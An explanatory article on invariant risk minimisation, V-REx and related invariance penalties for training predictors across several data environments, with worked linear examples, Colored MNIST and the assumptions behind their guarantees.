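# Invariant risk minimisation and variance-based invariance penalties: what they assume and where they break down

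## Background: learning from several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are methods for training a predictive model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or countries. Ordinary training pools the sources, whereas IRM and V-REx keep them separate and penalise the model for behaving differently from one to the next, in the hope that it will drop patterns that hold in some sources but not others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx. Ordinary training has been hard to beat, and Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM as the better method was limited.

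### How pooled training goes wrong

The usual illustration is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can do well on such a collection by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Nothing during training indicates the problem, because the landscape rule does reduce the training error. Even a training error of zero would not rule the problem out, because, as Lopez-Paz describes it, the network can apply the landscape rule to the majority of pictures and memorise the exceptions.

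The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and not cow. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Their classifier got 19% of images wrong at the locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region, with much the same mix of species. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, where lighting and camera type also differed, which suggests that the scenery behind the animal was only part of the problem.

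Larger models still have this problem. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that an adapted version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reached 85% accuracy on African camera-trap images and 16% on American ones, though some of the drop may be due to differences in species between the two regions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 kinds of misleading visual cue, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene that leads a model to answer "rainy". OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly but only 50% of those with a misleading cue, where guessing would give 41%. The two sets contained different questions, so difficulty may explain some of the gap, and o3 is now an old model.

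In medicine the source is often the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* examined ten models that turn tissue images into general-purpose features. From those features one could predict (*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, 2025)

 the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer, and the misclassified cancers tended to resemble other images from the same centre. Work on this continues: *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a benchmark with images from 34 centres, which differ in staining, scanners and laboratory protocols.

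### Environments and risk

An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution of inputs X and target Y. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Pooling the two collections shows a strong link between grass and cows but hides how the link varies between countries. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that machine learning routinely discards this information by shuffling the data. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, carefully mixed writers between the training and test sets, and so lost any record of what stays stable from one writer to the next.

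A spurious feature predicts the target in training, but its relation to the target changes between environments. An invariant feature has the same relation to the target in every environment considered. The grass is spurious, and the shape of the animal is presumably invariant.

The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from environment e.

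Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, chooses the predictor f with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data. The goal in this field is instead a low worst-case risk, the maximum of R_e(f) over every environment e the predictor might meet, including environments that supplied no training data. That maximum can't be computed from the training set, and no method can cope with arbitrary new environments. Whether a method works therefore depends on what it assumes about how environments may differ.

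### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and target factorises as P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X), and either factor can change between environments. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A change in P(Y|X) is usually called concept shift or, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), concept drift. The two can occur together. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of a change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined where the inputs of two environments do not overlap. For example, if one environment has no beach photographs, its data cannot show what a beach implies about the animal.

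The kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, moving from pasture to beach is covariate shift, because a cow on a beach is still a cow and the correct label does not change. But if the input is only the background colour, the label to expect from it changes a great deal. The narrower term "invariant covariate shift" means that the distribution of the invariant features changes while the target given those features does not.

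### The two-feature model

A small linear model makes all of this exact. It consists of structural equations, each of which sets one variable from its direct causes plus some noise of its own:

X1 = N1

Y = X1 + NY

X2 = Y + N2

The noise terms are independent with mean zero and variances σ1², σY² and σ2². X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. For example, X1 could be an exposure, Y a disease and X2 a symptom. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, or changes their noise, and leaves the rest unchanged. Each intervention gives a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use this model with σ1² = σY² and σ2² = 1. Separate variances make it easier to see the effect of each change.

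Take the predictor aX1 + bX2. Since X2 = X1 + NY + N2, its error is

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)NY − bN2.

The three terms are independent with mean zero, so the cross-products vanish on squaring and averaging. The squared-error risk is

R(a, b) = (a + b − 1)²σ1² + (1 − b)²σY² + b²σ2².

The causal predictor uses only the direct cause (a = 1, b = 0) and has risk σY². The anti-causal predictor uses only the effect (a = 0, b = 1) and has risk σ2². The best predictor within a single environment uses both, with b = σY²/(σY² + σ2²) and a = 1 − b, so it puts more weight on X2 when Y is noisier or X2 is less noisy. These weights depend on the variances, which are specific to each environment.

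Arjovsky and colleagues consider two training environments, one with σ1² = σY² = 10 and the other with σ1² = σY² = 20, with σ2² = 1 in both. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM gives a = 1/16 and b = 15/16. Its risks are 0.92 and 0.96, while the causal predictor's are 10 and 20, so a comparison of training errors would favour ERM's predictor. But in a new environment where σ2² is 100 and the other two variances are 10, ERM's predictor has a risk of 88 and the causal predictor still has a risk of 10. ERM's predictor has the higher risk once σ2² exceeds σY² by about 13%. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow interventions that fix X2 at a value such as a million, regardless of Y. Over this wider set of environments, only the causal predictor has a finite worst-case risk, provided that σY² is bounded.

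Minimising the larger of the two training risks instead of their average gives a slightly worse result here. The environment with variance 20 has the higher risk for every choice of a and b, so the method fits that environment alone and gives b = 20/21. No reweighting of the two environments brings b below 10/11. Another popular approach, using only features with the same distribution in every environment, leaves no usable features here because the only linear combination of X1 and X2 with equal variance in both environments is zero.

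The three variances also separate the kinds of shift:

| What changes | Y given X1 | Y given X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| σ1² | unchanged | unchanged |
| σ2² | unchanged | changes |
| σY² | same mean, different spread | changes |

A change in σ1² alone is covariate shift, and also invariant covariate shift, for a model that uses both features. It is concept shift for a model that uses only X2, because the best coefficient on X2 alone, (σ1² + σY²)/(σ1² + σY² + σ2²), depends on σ1².

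### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built an image task with much the same structure, and it became the standard test for these methods. They start from the MNIST digits and give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final one. They then colour the digit red or green according to the final label, but reverse the colour in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

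Here shape corresponds to X1 and colour to X2, since the label determines the colour. A model that classifies shapes perfectly is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. Even in the first training environment, colour alone gives odds of 4 to 1 for the label it indicates, while shape alone gives only 3 to 1, so the most accurate rule using both features follows colour whenever they disagree. The label noise is 25% for every digit in every environment, which is more uniform than in most real data. The section on benchmarks covers how trained models score on the task.

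### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of using several environments to find stable relations is older than IRM. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP) to discover which measured variables cause Y. They assume that some set of variables predicts Y by a linear rule with the same coefficients in every environment, and that the residuals are independent of those variables and have the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y satisfy both assumptions as long as no intervention changes the equation for Y.

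ICP tests every subset of the variables for this property and keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. A quick version fits one regression per subset to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. If the assumption holds and each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every variable ICP keeps is a true cause.

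In the two-feature model, let σY² = σ2² = 1 and let σ1² be 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The empty set fails, because the variance of Y goes from 2 to 5. X2 alone fails, because its coefficient goes from 2/3 to 5/6. X1 alone passes, and so does the pair, whose coefficients are 1/2 and 1/2 in both environments. ICP returns X1, the only feature in both passing sets, which is the true cause of Y. If only σ2² had differed, the empty set would also have passed and ICP would have named no cause. ICP is a cautious method that never identifies a cause from a single environment.

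However, ICP requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, which is a strict condition. In the environments of Arjovsky and colleagues, σY² is 10 and then 20, so the residuals of the true cause have different variances and ICP rejects it. X2 alone has residual variances of 0.95 and 0.98. A small sample could easily fail to distinguish them, and ICP would then name X2, an effect, as the cause. ICP's guarantee does not apply here because the data violate its assumption. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 30 variables already have more than a billion subsets. In photographs, the variables are pixels, which do not cause the object shown, such as a cow.

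Unlike ICP, IRM and V-REx do not search over subsets of variables, and they place weaker conditions on the residuals. IRM requires only that one predictor be optimal in every environment, whatever the size of its errors. V-REx requires the average loss to be equal across environments, so it has some of ICP's difficulty when the noise varies between them.

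## IRM: one predictor that is optimal in every environment

IRM splits a predictor into a representation φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction, so that f(x) = w(φ(x)). w is called a classifier even when Y is a number. In a neural network, φ is typically everything up to the last layer, and w is the last layer. If φ leaves out a spurious feature, the predictor can't use it.

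Arjovsky and colleagues then pose this problem:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to the condition that in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower risk than w.

Here w∘φ means "apply φ, then w", and the sum runs over the training environments. To check a representation φ, one could fit a separate classifier on top of it in each environment and see whether a single classifier is among the best in all of them. IRM picks the pair (φ, w) with the lowest total risk among those where w is such a classifier for φ.

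Suppose the two-feature model has σ1² = σY² = 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, with σ2² = 1 in both. X1 alone satisfies the IRM condition because its best coefficient is 1 in both environments. X2 alone narrowly fails, because its best coefficient is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. Using both features also fails, because the best weight on X2 changes from 10/11 to 20/21.

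### The constraint as a condition on means

For the usual losses, the constraint has a simple equivalent. Suppose the classifier outputs the number c whenever the representation takes the value h. Its expected squared error there is

E[(Y − c)² | φ(X) = h] = Var(Y | φ(X) = h) + (E[Y | φ(X) = h] − c)².

The choice of c has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero when c is the expected target given h. An unrestricted classifier can choose c separately for each h, so the best classifier in an environment is simply that environment's conditional mean. One classifier is therefore optimal in two environments exactly when

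E[Y | φ(X) = h] is the same in both, for every h that occurs in both.

Cross-entropy gives the same result. If Y is 0 or 1 and p is the probability of a 1 given h, then p is also the expected target. The average loss from predicting a probability q is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its derivative is zero only at q = p. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves the result for both losses in its appendix and notes a technical exception. If the representation determines the label completely, the best log-odds are infinite and no optimal classifier exists, so the definition must instead allow classifiers that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

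The condition applies only to values of h that occur in more than one environment. A representation whose values never overlap between environments therefore satisfies it automatically, even if the features it encodes are entirely spurious.

With squared error, IRM requires only the mean of Y given φ(X) to match across environments. In the example, Y given X1 = x has mean x in both environments, but its variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so IRM accepts X1 while ICP rejects it. For a binary target, matching the mean is the same as matching the distribution, because the mean determines the whole distribution. Lopez-Paz therefore writes the constraint for cross-entropy as a conditional independence, meaning that once φ(X) is known, the environment gives no further information about Y.

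A predictor's risk can vary between environments even if the conditional distribution of the label given the feature it uses does not. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with a label of −1 or 1 and two features, U and V, which each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment the expected label is 0.3U given U alone, and 0.3V given V alone. But V is 0 more often in some environments than in others, and it doesn't help predict the label when it is 0. Under squared loss with a factor of ½, the predictor 0.3U has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, while the risk of 0.3V ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If V is 0 less often than U in all the training environments, IRM yields 0.3V, which has the higher worst-case risk.

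A stricter rule would avoid this by requiring the same joint distribution of Y and φ(X) in every environment, which makes the risks equal. But no representation can satisfy this rule when the distribution of Y varies. In the two-feature example, the variance of Y goes from 20 to 40, so the rule would exclude even the causal predictor.

### Deriving IRMv1

The constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Every candidate φ requires the best classifier in each environment, and φ changes at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues start by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

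minimise Σ_e [R_e(w∘φ) + λ D_e(w, φ)],

where D_e measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and the penalty weight λ sets how strongly this counts against the risk.

For a linear classifier and squared error, the squared distance between w and the environment's own least-squares solution is the obvious choice of D_e, but it works badly because gradient descent can move away from the right answer. Let φ(x) = (x1, c·x2) and w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is X1 for every c, and c controls how much of X2 remains available to a classifier. The right answer is c = 0, where the distance is zero. For any other c, the squared distance in the environment with variance 10 is 0.83(1 + 1/c²), which is 1.7 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1. It grows as c shrinks because least squares uses a larger coefficient to undo the shrinking. Gradient descent would therefore increase c.

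The way out is to avoid solving for the least-squares solution at all. That solution satisfies the normal equations,

E[φ(X)(w·φ(X) − Y)] = 0,

which require the error to average to zero when multiplied by each feature. The squared length of the left-hand side measures how badly w violates them. In the same example it is (cσY²)² = 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

With this version, a model could still bring the penalty close to zero without becoming any more invariant. Dividing φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the violation 1,000 times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w and searching over φ alone. This doesn't rule out any predictors, because a change to φ can make up for any non-zero choice of w.

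Their Theorem 4 shows that for linear predictors, w can be a single number. Write the predictor as a vector v of coefficients on the inputs, and assume that the risk is convex and differentiable in v. The theorem states that v can be split into a linear representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

v·∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e.

This expression is the rate at which the risk changes as we scale v. For one direction of the proof, if a classifier w on top of φ is optimal, then scaling w cannot reduce the risk. Scaling w is the same as scaling v, so scaling v cannot reduce it either. For the other direction, we can take v·x as the only feature. If scaling v does not reduce the risk in any environment, then 1 is the optimal classifier on top of that feature in all of them.

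So w becomes the fixed number 1, the representation becomes the entire predictor f, and the practical method is IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²].

For squared error the derivative is 2E[f(X)(f(X) − Y)]. It is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not improve them. The penalty also works with cross-entropy and other convex losses, and f can be a neural network. Squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative overstates the true square on average, so the paper's sample code multiplies two estimates from separate halves of the data.

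With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM. As λ grows, it approaches IRM with a scalar classifier. Kamath and colleagues prove that scalar classifiers and linear classifiers of any dimension allow exactly the same predictors. Every predictor that satisfies the original IRM constraint also satisfies the scalar one, but the reverse can fail when the relations are not linear.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids the two-level problem in a different way, which allows nonlinear classifiers. It gives each environment its own classifier, predicts with the average of them all, and adjusts each classifier in turn to reduce the risk in its own environment. If the process reaches a point where no adjustment helps, the average is optimal in every environment. Otherwise, some other classifier would do better in one environment, and changing that environment's own classifier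 could make the average equal to the better one. This argument requires only that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers also be permitted. However, the process is not guaranteed to reach such a point.

### Ellipses and the zero predictor

For squared error, the condition in Theorem 4 is a quadratic equation in the coefficients. In the two-feature model it is

(a + b)(a + b − 1)σ1² − b(1 − b)σY² + b²σ2² = 0,

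which describes an ellipse in the plane of a and b. With more inputs it describes an ellipsoid. Each environment has its own ellipse, and the linear predictors that pass are the points where all the ellipses meet. Every ellipse goes through its environment's own least-squares solution, which differs from one environment to the next. Every ellipse also goes through the causal predictor (1, 0), because setting a = 1 and b = 0 makes all three terms zero whatever the variances are.

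The terms are also zero when a = b = 0. This predictor always outputs 0, and multiplying 0 by anything leaves it at 0, so it passes the test in every environment. The original constraint is stricter, because a constant representation satisfies it only if Y has the same mean in every environment. IRMv1 relies on the risk to rule out the zero predictor, whose total risk in the example is 60, compared with 30 for the causal predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the set of solutions has separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

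### What the guarantee assumes

A predictor that passes in the training environments need not pass in new ones. Theorem 9 gives conditions under which it does. The model behind it is

Y = γ·Z1 + ε, and X = a fixed linear mixture of Z1 and Z2.

Z1 contains the invariant features and Z2 contains everything else. The inputs are a mixture of the two, so they need not correspond one-to-one to the underlying variables. The lack of such a correspondence was an obstacle for ICP.

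The first assumption is that γ is the same in every environment, training or new, so the target's mean given Z1 is also the same in all of them. The assumption fails if a treatment works better in one hospital than another for reasons that Z1 doesn't capture.

The noise ε must also have mean zero and be independent of Z1 within each environment. A hidden common cause of Z1 and Y would violate this independence. The noise may be correlated with Z2, and in the two-feature model it is, because X2 contains NY. This correlation leads ERM to use X2.

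The equation for Y, the mixture and the predictor are all assumed to be linear. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which Y = X² and X is normally distributed around zero, with a variance that differs between environments. X is the only cause of Y and determines it exactly, but the only linear predictor that meets the invariance condition is zero. Ahuja and colleagues observe that even without linearity, if Y is any function g of its causes plus independent noise of mean zero, then g is optimal under squared error in every environment, even if the noise distribution differs between them. But without linearity, there is no proof that enough environments rule out every other predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to find one and could not.

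A single linear formula must also be able to recover Z1 from the inputs in every environment. If a sensor recorded only the sum X1 + X2, for example, no representation could isolate X1.

Finally, the training environments must differ enough from each other, a condition that Arjovsky and colleagues call "linear general position". Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. For every predictor other than the causal one, the gradients of its risk in the training environments must together span more than d − r dimensions. The condition also requires more than d − r + d/r training environments.

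Under these assumptions, Theorem 9 states that if a representation of rank r > 0 and its classifier satisfy the normal equations in every training environment, the resulting predictor is invariant in all environments. In the proof, satisfying the normal equations requires the representation to map each environment's gradient to zero. The vectors it maps to zero form a space of only d − r dimensions. For any candidate other than the causal predictor, the gradients span more dimensions than that, so only the causal predictor can satisfy the equations in every training environment.

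The theorem requires many environments. With 20 inputs, it requires 40 if the representation keeps one feature and 13 if it keeps ten. For the two-feature model, it requires four, since the representation has to keep X1 and drop X2, although two are enough in the example. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also proves that, given enough environments, almost every set of input covariances is in general position. This result is of limited use because real environments may differ in only one or two respects. Suppose that σ1² stays at 10 and σ2² at 1, and only σY² varies. The predictor X2 − 0.11X1 (more exactly, 0.1127) then has an error of 0.11X1 − N2, because NY cancels out. Its penalty is zero at every value of σY², so no number of such environments would exclude it. If the noise is normally distributed, it also satisfies the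 original constraint. Its risk is about 1.13, so IRM would select it over the causal predictor, whose risk is σY².

How one divides the data into environments matters too. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them can't help identify which correlations are unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create differences between environments but destroy the invariance IRM relies on. For example, putting high values of Y in one environment and low values in the other would make the mean of Y given X1 differ between them.

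These assumptions do not fix the variance of ε. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the noise in Y to vary within a finite range, arguing that noise levels vary in real problems and that the best prediction rule stays the same when they do. In the example, the causal predictor therefore satisfies IRM even though its risk doubles from one environment to the other.

### The two-feature model in numbers

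When σ1² = σY² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the two ellipses meet only at the causal predictor and the zero predictor. The condition in each environment is σY²·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) − b(1 − b)] + b² = 0. If it holds for both 10 and 20, the bracket and b must both be zero. This leaves a(a − 1) = 0, so a is either 1 (the causal predictor) or 0 (the zero predictor).

ERM's predictor, with a = 1/16 and b = 15/16, fails the test by a modest amount. Its derivative is 30(15 − σY²)/256, or 0.586 in the first environment and −0.586 in the second: slightly smaller predictions would suit the first and slightly larger ones the second. The squares add up to 0.687. ERM's total risk is 1.875 and the causal predictor's is 30. The causal predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if

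λ > (30 − 1.875)/0.687 ≈ 41.

Values of λ can't be compared between papers without checking how each paper scales the loss. Kamath and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which halves the risks and reduces the squared derivatives to a quarter, so the threshold becomes 82.

The causal predictor can have a lower objective than the ERM predictor without being the minimum. At λ = 41 both have an objective of about 30, but a compromise between them has an objective of 10.7. The table below shows the predictors found by minimising the objective numerically. Its last column is the risk in a new environment where σ2² is 100 and the other two variances are 10.

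| Predictor | a | b | Total training risk | Total squared derivative | Risk in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (λ = 0) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 88 |
| IRMv1, λ = 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 7.1 | 0.088 | 35 |
| IRMv1, λ = 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 18.4 | 0.0024 | 12 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 26.9 | under 0.00001 | 9.3 |
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |

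The weight on X2 falls slowly as λ grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of λ. Because σ1² and σY² double together, the two ellipses touch at the causal predictor without crossing, and a predictor can move some way along both of them while the penalty stays small. Giving X2 a small weight b reduces the total risk in proportion to b but adds to the penalty only in proportion to b⁴, so every finite λ leaves some weight on X2. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for a version of this problem multiplies the risk by 0.00001, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000.

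*Invariant Risk Minimization* also reports simulations on a larger version of the example, with ten dimensions each for X1 and X2 and 1,000 samples from each of three training environments. In four of the eight set-ups the noise in Y varied between environments, and in the other four the noise in X2 did. Some set-ups replaced the inputs with a linear mixture of them, and some added a hidden variable that influenced X1, Y and X2, which violates the theorem's assumptions. IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP tended to reject most of the true causes. The simulations are a favourable test because they share the theory's linear structure, but three environments were enough even though the theorem would require 13 if the representation kept ten features.

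## V-REx: equal risk in every environment, and the even noise it needs

V-REx needs only one number from each environment, the predictor's risk there. It minimises

(1/m) Σ_e R_e(f) + λ Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)),

where m is the number of training environments and the variance is the mean squared distance of the m risks from their average. With λ = 0 this is ERM. As λ grows, V-REx approaches a constrained problem, which is to find the lowest risk among the predictors whose risk is the same in every training environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the sum of the risks instead of their average, so its penalty weight must be m times as large for the same result. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, extend the objective to any probability distribution over environments, so some environments can count for more than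 others.

A model needs low risk as well as equal risk across environments. A classifier that gives each of two labels a probability of ½, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy of 0.69 in every environment, so its penalty is zero. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained networks on Colored MNIST to have the same risk in both training environments, but set that risk at arbitrary levels instead of minimising it. The resulting networks used the digit's colour instead of its shape to predict the label.

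### Weights that can turn negative

V-REx grew out of robust optimisation, which looks for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of distributions. If the set consists of all mixtures of the training environments, the worst case is the single environment with the highest risk, because a weighted average of risks cannot exceed the largest of them. Minimising this largest risk is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

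Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) enlarges the set by allowing negative weights. It minimises the largest value of

Σ_e q_e R_e(f), where the weights q_e sum to 1 and none is below q_min.

The worst choice puts q_min on every environment except the hardest, which gets all the remaining weight. The objective is therefore

(1 − m·q_min) max_e R_e(f) + q_min Σ_e R_e(f).

Setting q_min = 0 gives group DRO. With two environments and q_min = −1, the objective is twice the larger risk minus the smaller one, so doing worse in the easier environment can lower the objective. As q_min falls towards minus infinity, the objective stays finite only for predictors with equal risks.

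Negative weights amount to extrapolation because a risk is an average over a distribution, so weighting the risks has the same effect as weighting the distributions. Colored MNIST reverses the colour in 20% of cases in its first training environment and 10% in its second. Weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, which is the reversal rate in the test environment. For any predictor, the test risk is therefore eight times the first training risk minus seven times the second, so a predictor with equal training risks has that same risk at test.

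*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes this as flattening the "risk plane", meaning the risk as a function of the data distribution. A flat plane protects only against shifts in the directions in which the training environments already differ. If both training environments had reversed the colour in 10% of cases, no weights would have produced the test environment. Weights can also be too extreme. For example, 10 and −9 would reverse the colour in 110% of cases, which requires negative probabilities.

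In the two-feature model, let σ1² = σY² = 10 in both environments, and let σ2² be 1 in one and 3 in the other. Because the risk is linear in σ2², MM-REx minimises the risk in an imaginary environment where σ2² = 3 − 2q_min. The weight on X2 is 0.83 under ERM, 0.77 under group DRO, and 0.67 under MM-REx with q_min = −1. MM-REx's weight on X2 approaches zero as q_min goes to minus infinity.

### From pairwise differences to variance

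With two environments, the MM-REx objective equals the average risk plus (½ − q_min)|R_1 − R_2|. V-REx squares the difference instead of taking its absolute value. For any number of environments, expanding the square and averaging over all m² pairs gives

mean of (R_i − R_j)² = 2 × (mean of R_i²) − 2 × (mean of R_i)² = 2 Var(R_1, …, R_m).

The variance is therefore half the mean squared pairwise difference, or (R_1 − R_2)²/4 for two environments.

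V-REx can still give an environment a negative weight. Differentiating its objective shows that each gradient step weights environment e by

(1/m)[1 + 2λ(R_e − average risk)].

These weights sum to 1, and an environment's weight is negative if its risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the average. They change smoothly during training, whereas the MM-REx weights jump whenever a different environment becomes the hardest. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx was simpler, more stable and more effective in practice than MM-REx.

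The table below shows the predictors V-REx selects in the example. In every row a = 1 − b.

| Predictor | b | Risk, σ2² = 1 | Risk, σ2² = 3 | Risk in new environment, σ2² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (λ = 0) | 0.83 | 0.97 | 2.4 | 70 |
| V-REx, λ = 10 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 33 |
| V-REx, λ = 1,000 | 0.16 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| V-REx, λ = 100,000 | 0.04 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Causal | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

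V-REx makes the risks equal by raising both, and the lower one rises more. As with IRMv1, the weight on X2 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of λ. The model can still rely somewhat on X2 when the training risks are nearly equal. At λ = 1,000 they differ by less than 1%, but the risk would be 32 in an environment where σ2² is 1,000.

### When equal risk identifies the causes

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also proves two theorems about when exactly equal risks lead to the causal predictor. Both have three premises.

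The direct causes of Y must be among the inputs. Otherwise no function of the inputs can reproduce the equation for Y.

The environments must come from interventions on the inputs, which do not change the equation for Y or its noise. In the two-feature model, σ1² and σ2² may change but σY² may not. This excludes Arjovsky and colleagues' example, where σY² doubles from one environment to the other.

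The noise in Y must also be even across inputs, which means that the best possible prediction has the same expected loss at every input. Under squared error, this holds when Y is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise.

Theorem 1 covers linear models with squared error. For each input, it requires three environments, each fixing it at a different value. A predictor with equal risk in all these environments must then have the coefficients from the equation for Y, which are zero for every input that is not a direct cause of Y.

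To see why, suppose that a predictor has the wrong coefficient on some inputs. Among these, take an input X_j that does not influence any of the others. Let α be the amount by which its coefficient is wrong, and let S be the rest of the prediction error. Fixing X_j at a value x does not affect S, so the risk is

E[(αx + S)²] = α²x² + 2αE[S]x + E[S²].

This is a quadratic in x, so it takes any given value at most twice unless α is zero. The coefficient is assumed to be wrong, so α is not zero and the risk cannot be equal at three different values of x.

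The two-feature model shows why two values may not be enough. If an intervention fixes X2 at x, the predictor aX1 + bX2 has risk

(1 − a)²σ1² + σY² + b²x².

This is the same at x = 5 and x = −5 for every b. A third environment with X2 fixed at 0 would force b to be zero.

The proof uses only the equality of the risks. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, need fewer interventions because they also use the requirement that the common risk be as low as possible. The causal predictor has risk σY² in every environment, so the selected predictor cannot have a higher risk. If a single environment fixes X2 at 5, the expression above exceeds σY² unless a = 1 and b = 0. If the inputs have mean zero, it is therefore enough to have one environment for each input that fixes that input at a non-zero value. In fact, only the effects of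 Y generally need interventions. The other inputs only have to vary enough for their influences to be separated by regression.

Their general condition concerns the excess risk, which is a predictor's risk minus the causal predictor's. The causal predictor must be the only one whose excess risk is equal in every environment and not above zero. In the two-feature model the excess risk is

(a + b − 1)²σ1² − b(2 − b)σY² + b²σ2².

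If only σ2² varies, equal risk forces b to be zero. The remaining term, (a − 1)²σ1², is above zero unless a = 1. Two environments are therefore enough in the example with σ2² = 1 and σ2² = 3. Eastwood and colleagues do not require the inputs to depend linearly on each other, but they still assume that the causal predictor has equal risk in every environment. They point out that no method can infer causes from equal risks without this assumption.

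Theorem 2 does not assume linearity. It applies to losses such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution is the true one, and it includes an environment for every possible intervention on the inputs. The true distribution of Y given its causes has the same expected loss at every input, so its risk is equal in all of these environments. Any other predictor is wrong at some input x, so it has a higher risk than the true distribution in the environment that fixes the inputs at x. If that predictor's risk is equal across environments, it is therefore higher than the true distribution's in all of them. The theorem needs infinitely many environments, and the paper presents it as an explanation of the principle, not as a practical guarantee.

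### Two kinds of even noise

Let ν_e(h) be the irreducible error in environment e when the invariant features equal h, that is, the lowest expected loss any single prediction can achieve in that case.

Noise is even across inputs (homoskedasticity) if, in each environment, ν_e(h) is the same for every h. Noise is even across environments (domain-homoskedasticity) if, at each h, ν_e(h) is the same for every e. Neither condition implies the other. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, σY² differs between environments but not between values of X1, so the noise is even across inputs but not across environments. If a diagnosis is harder for older patients, but equally so in every hospital, the noise is even across environments but not across inputs.

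The literature uses "heteroskedasticity" and "homoskedasticity" inconsistently. By heteroskedasticity, statisticians usually mean noise that is uneven across inputs, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues mean noise that is uneven across environments. Eastwood and colleagues use "domain homoskedasticity" to mean that the causal predictor's overall risk is equal across environments.

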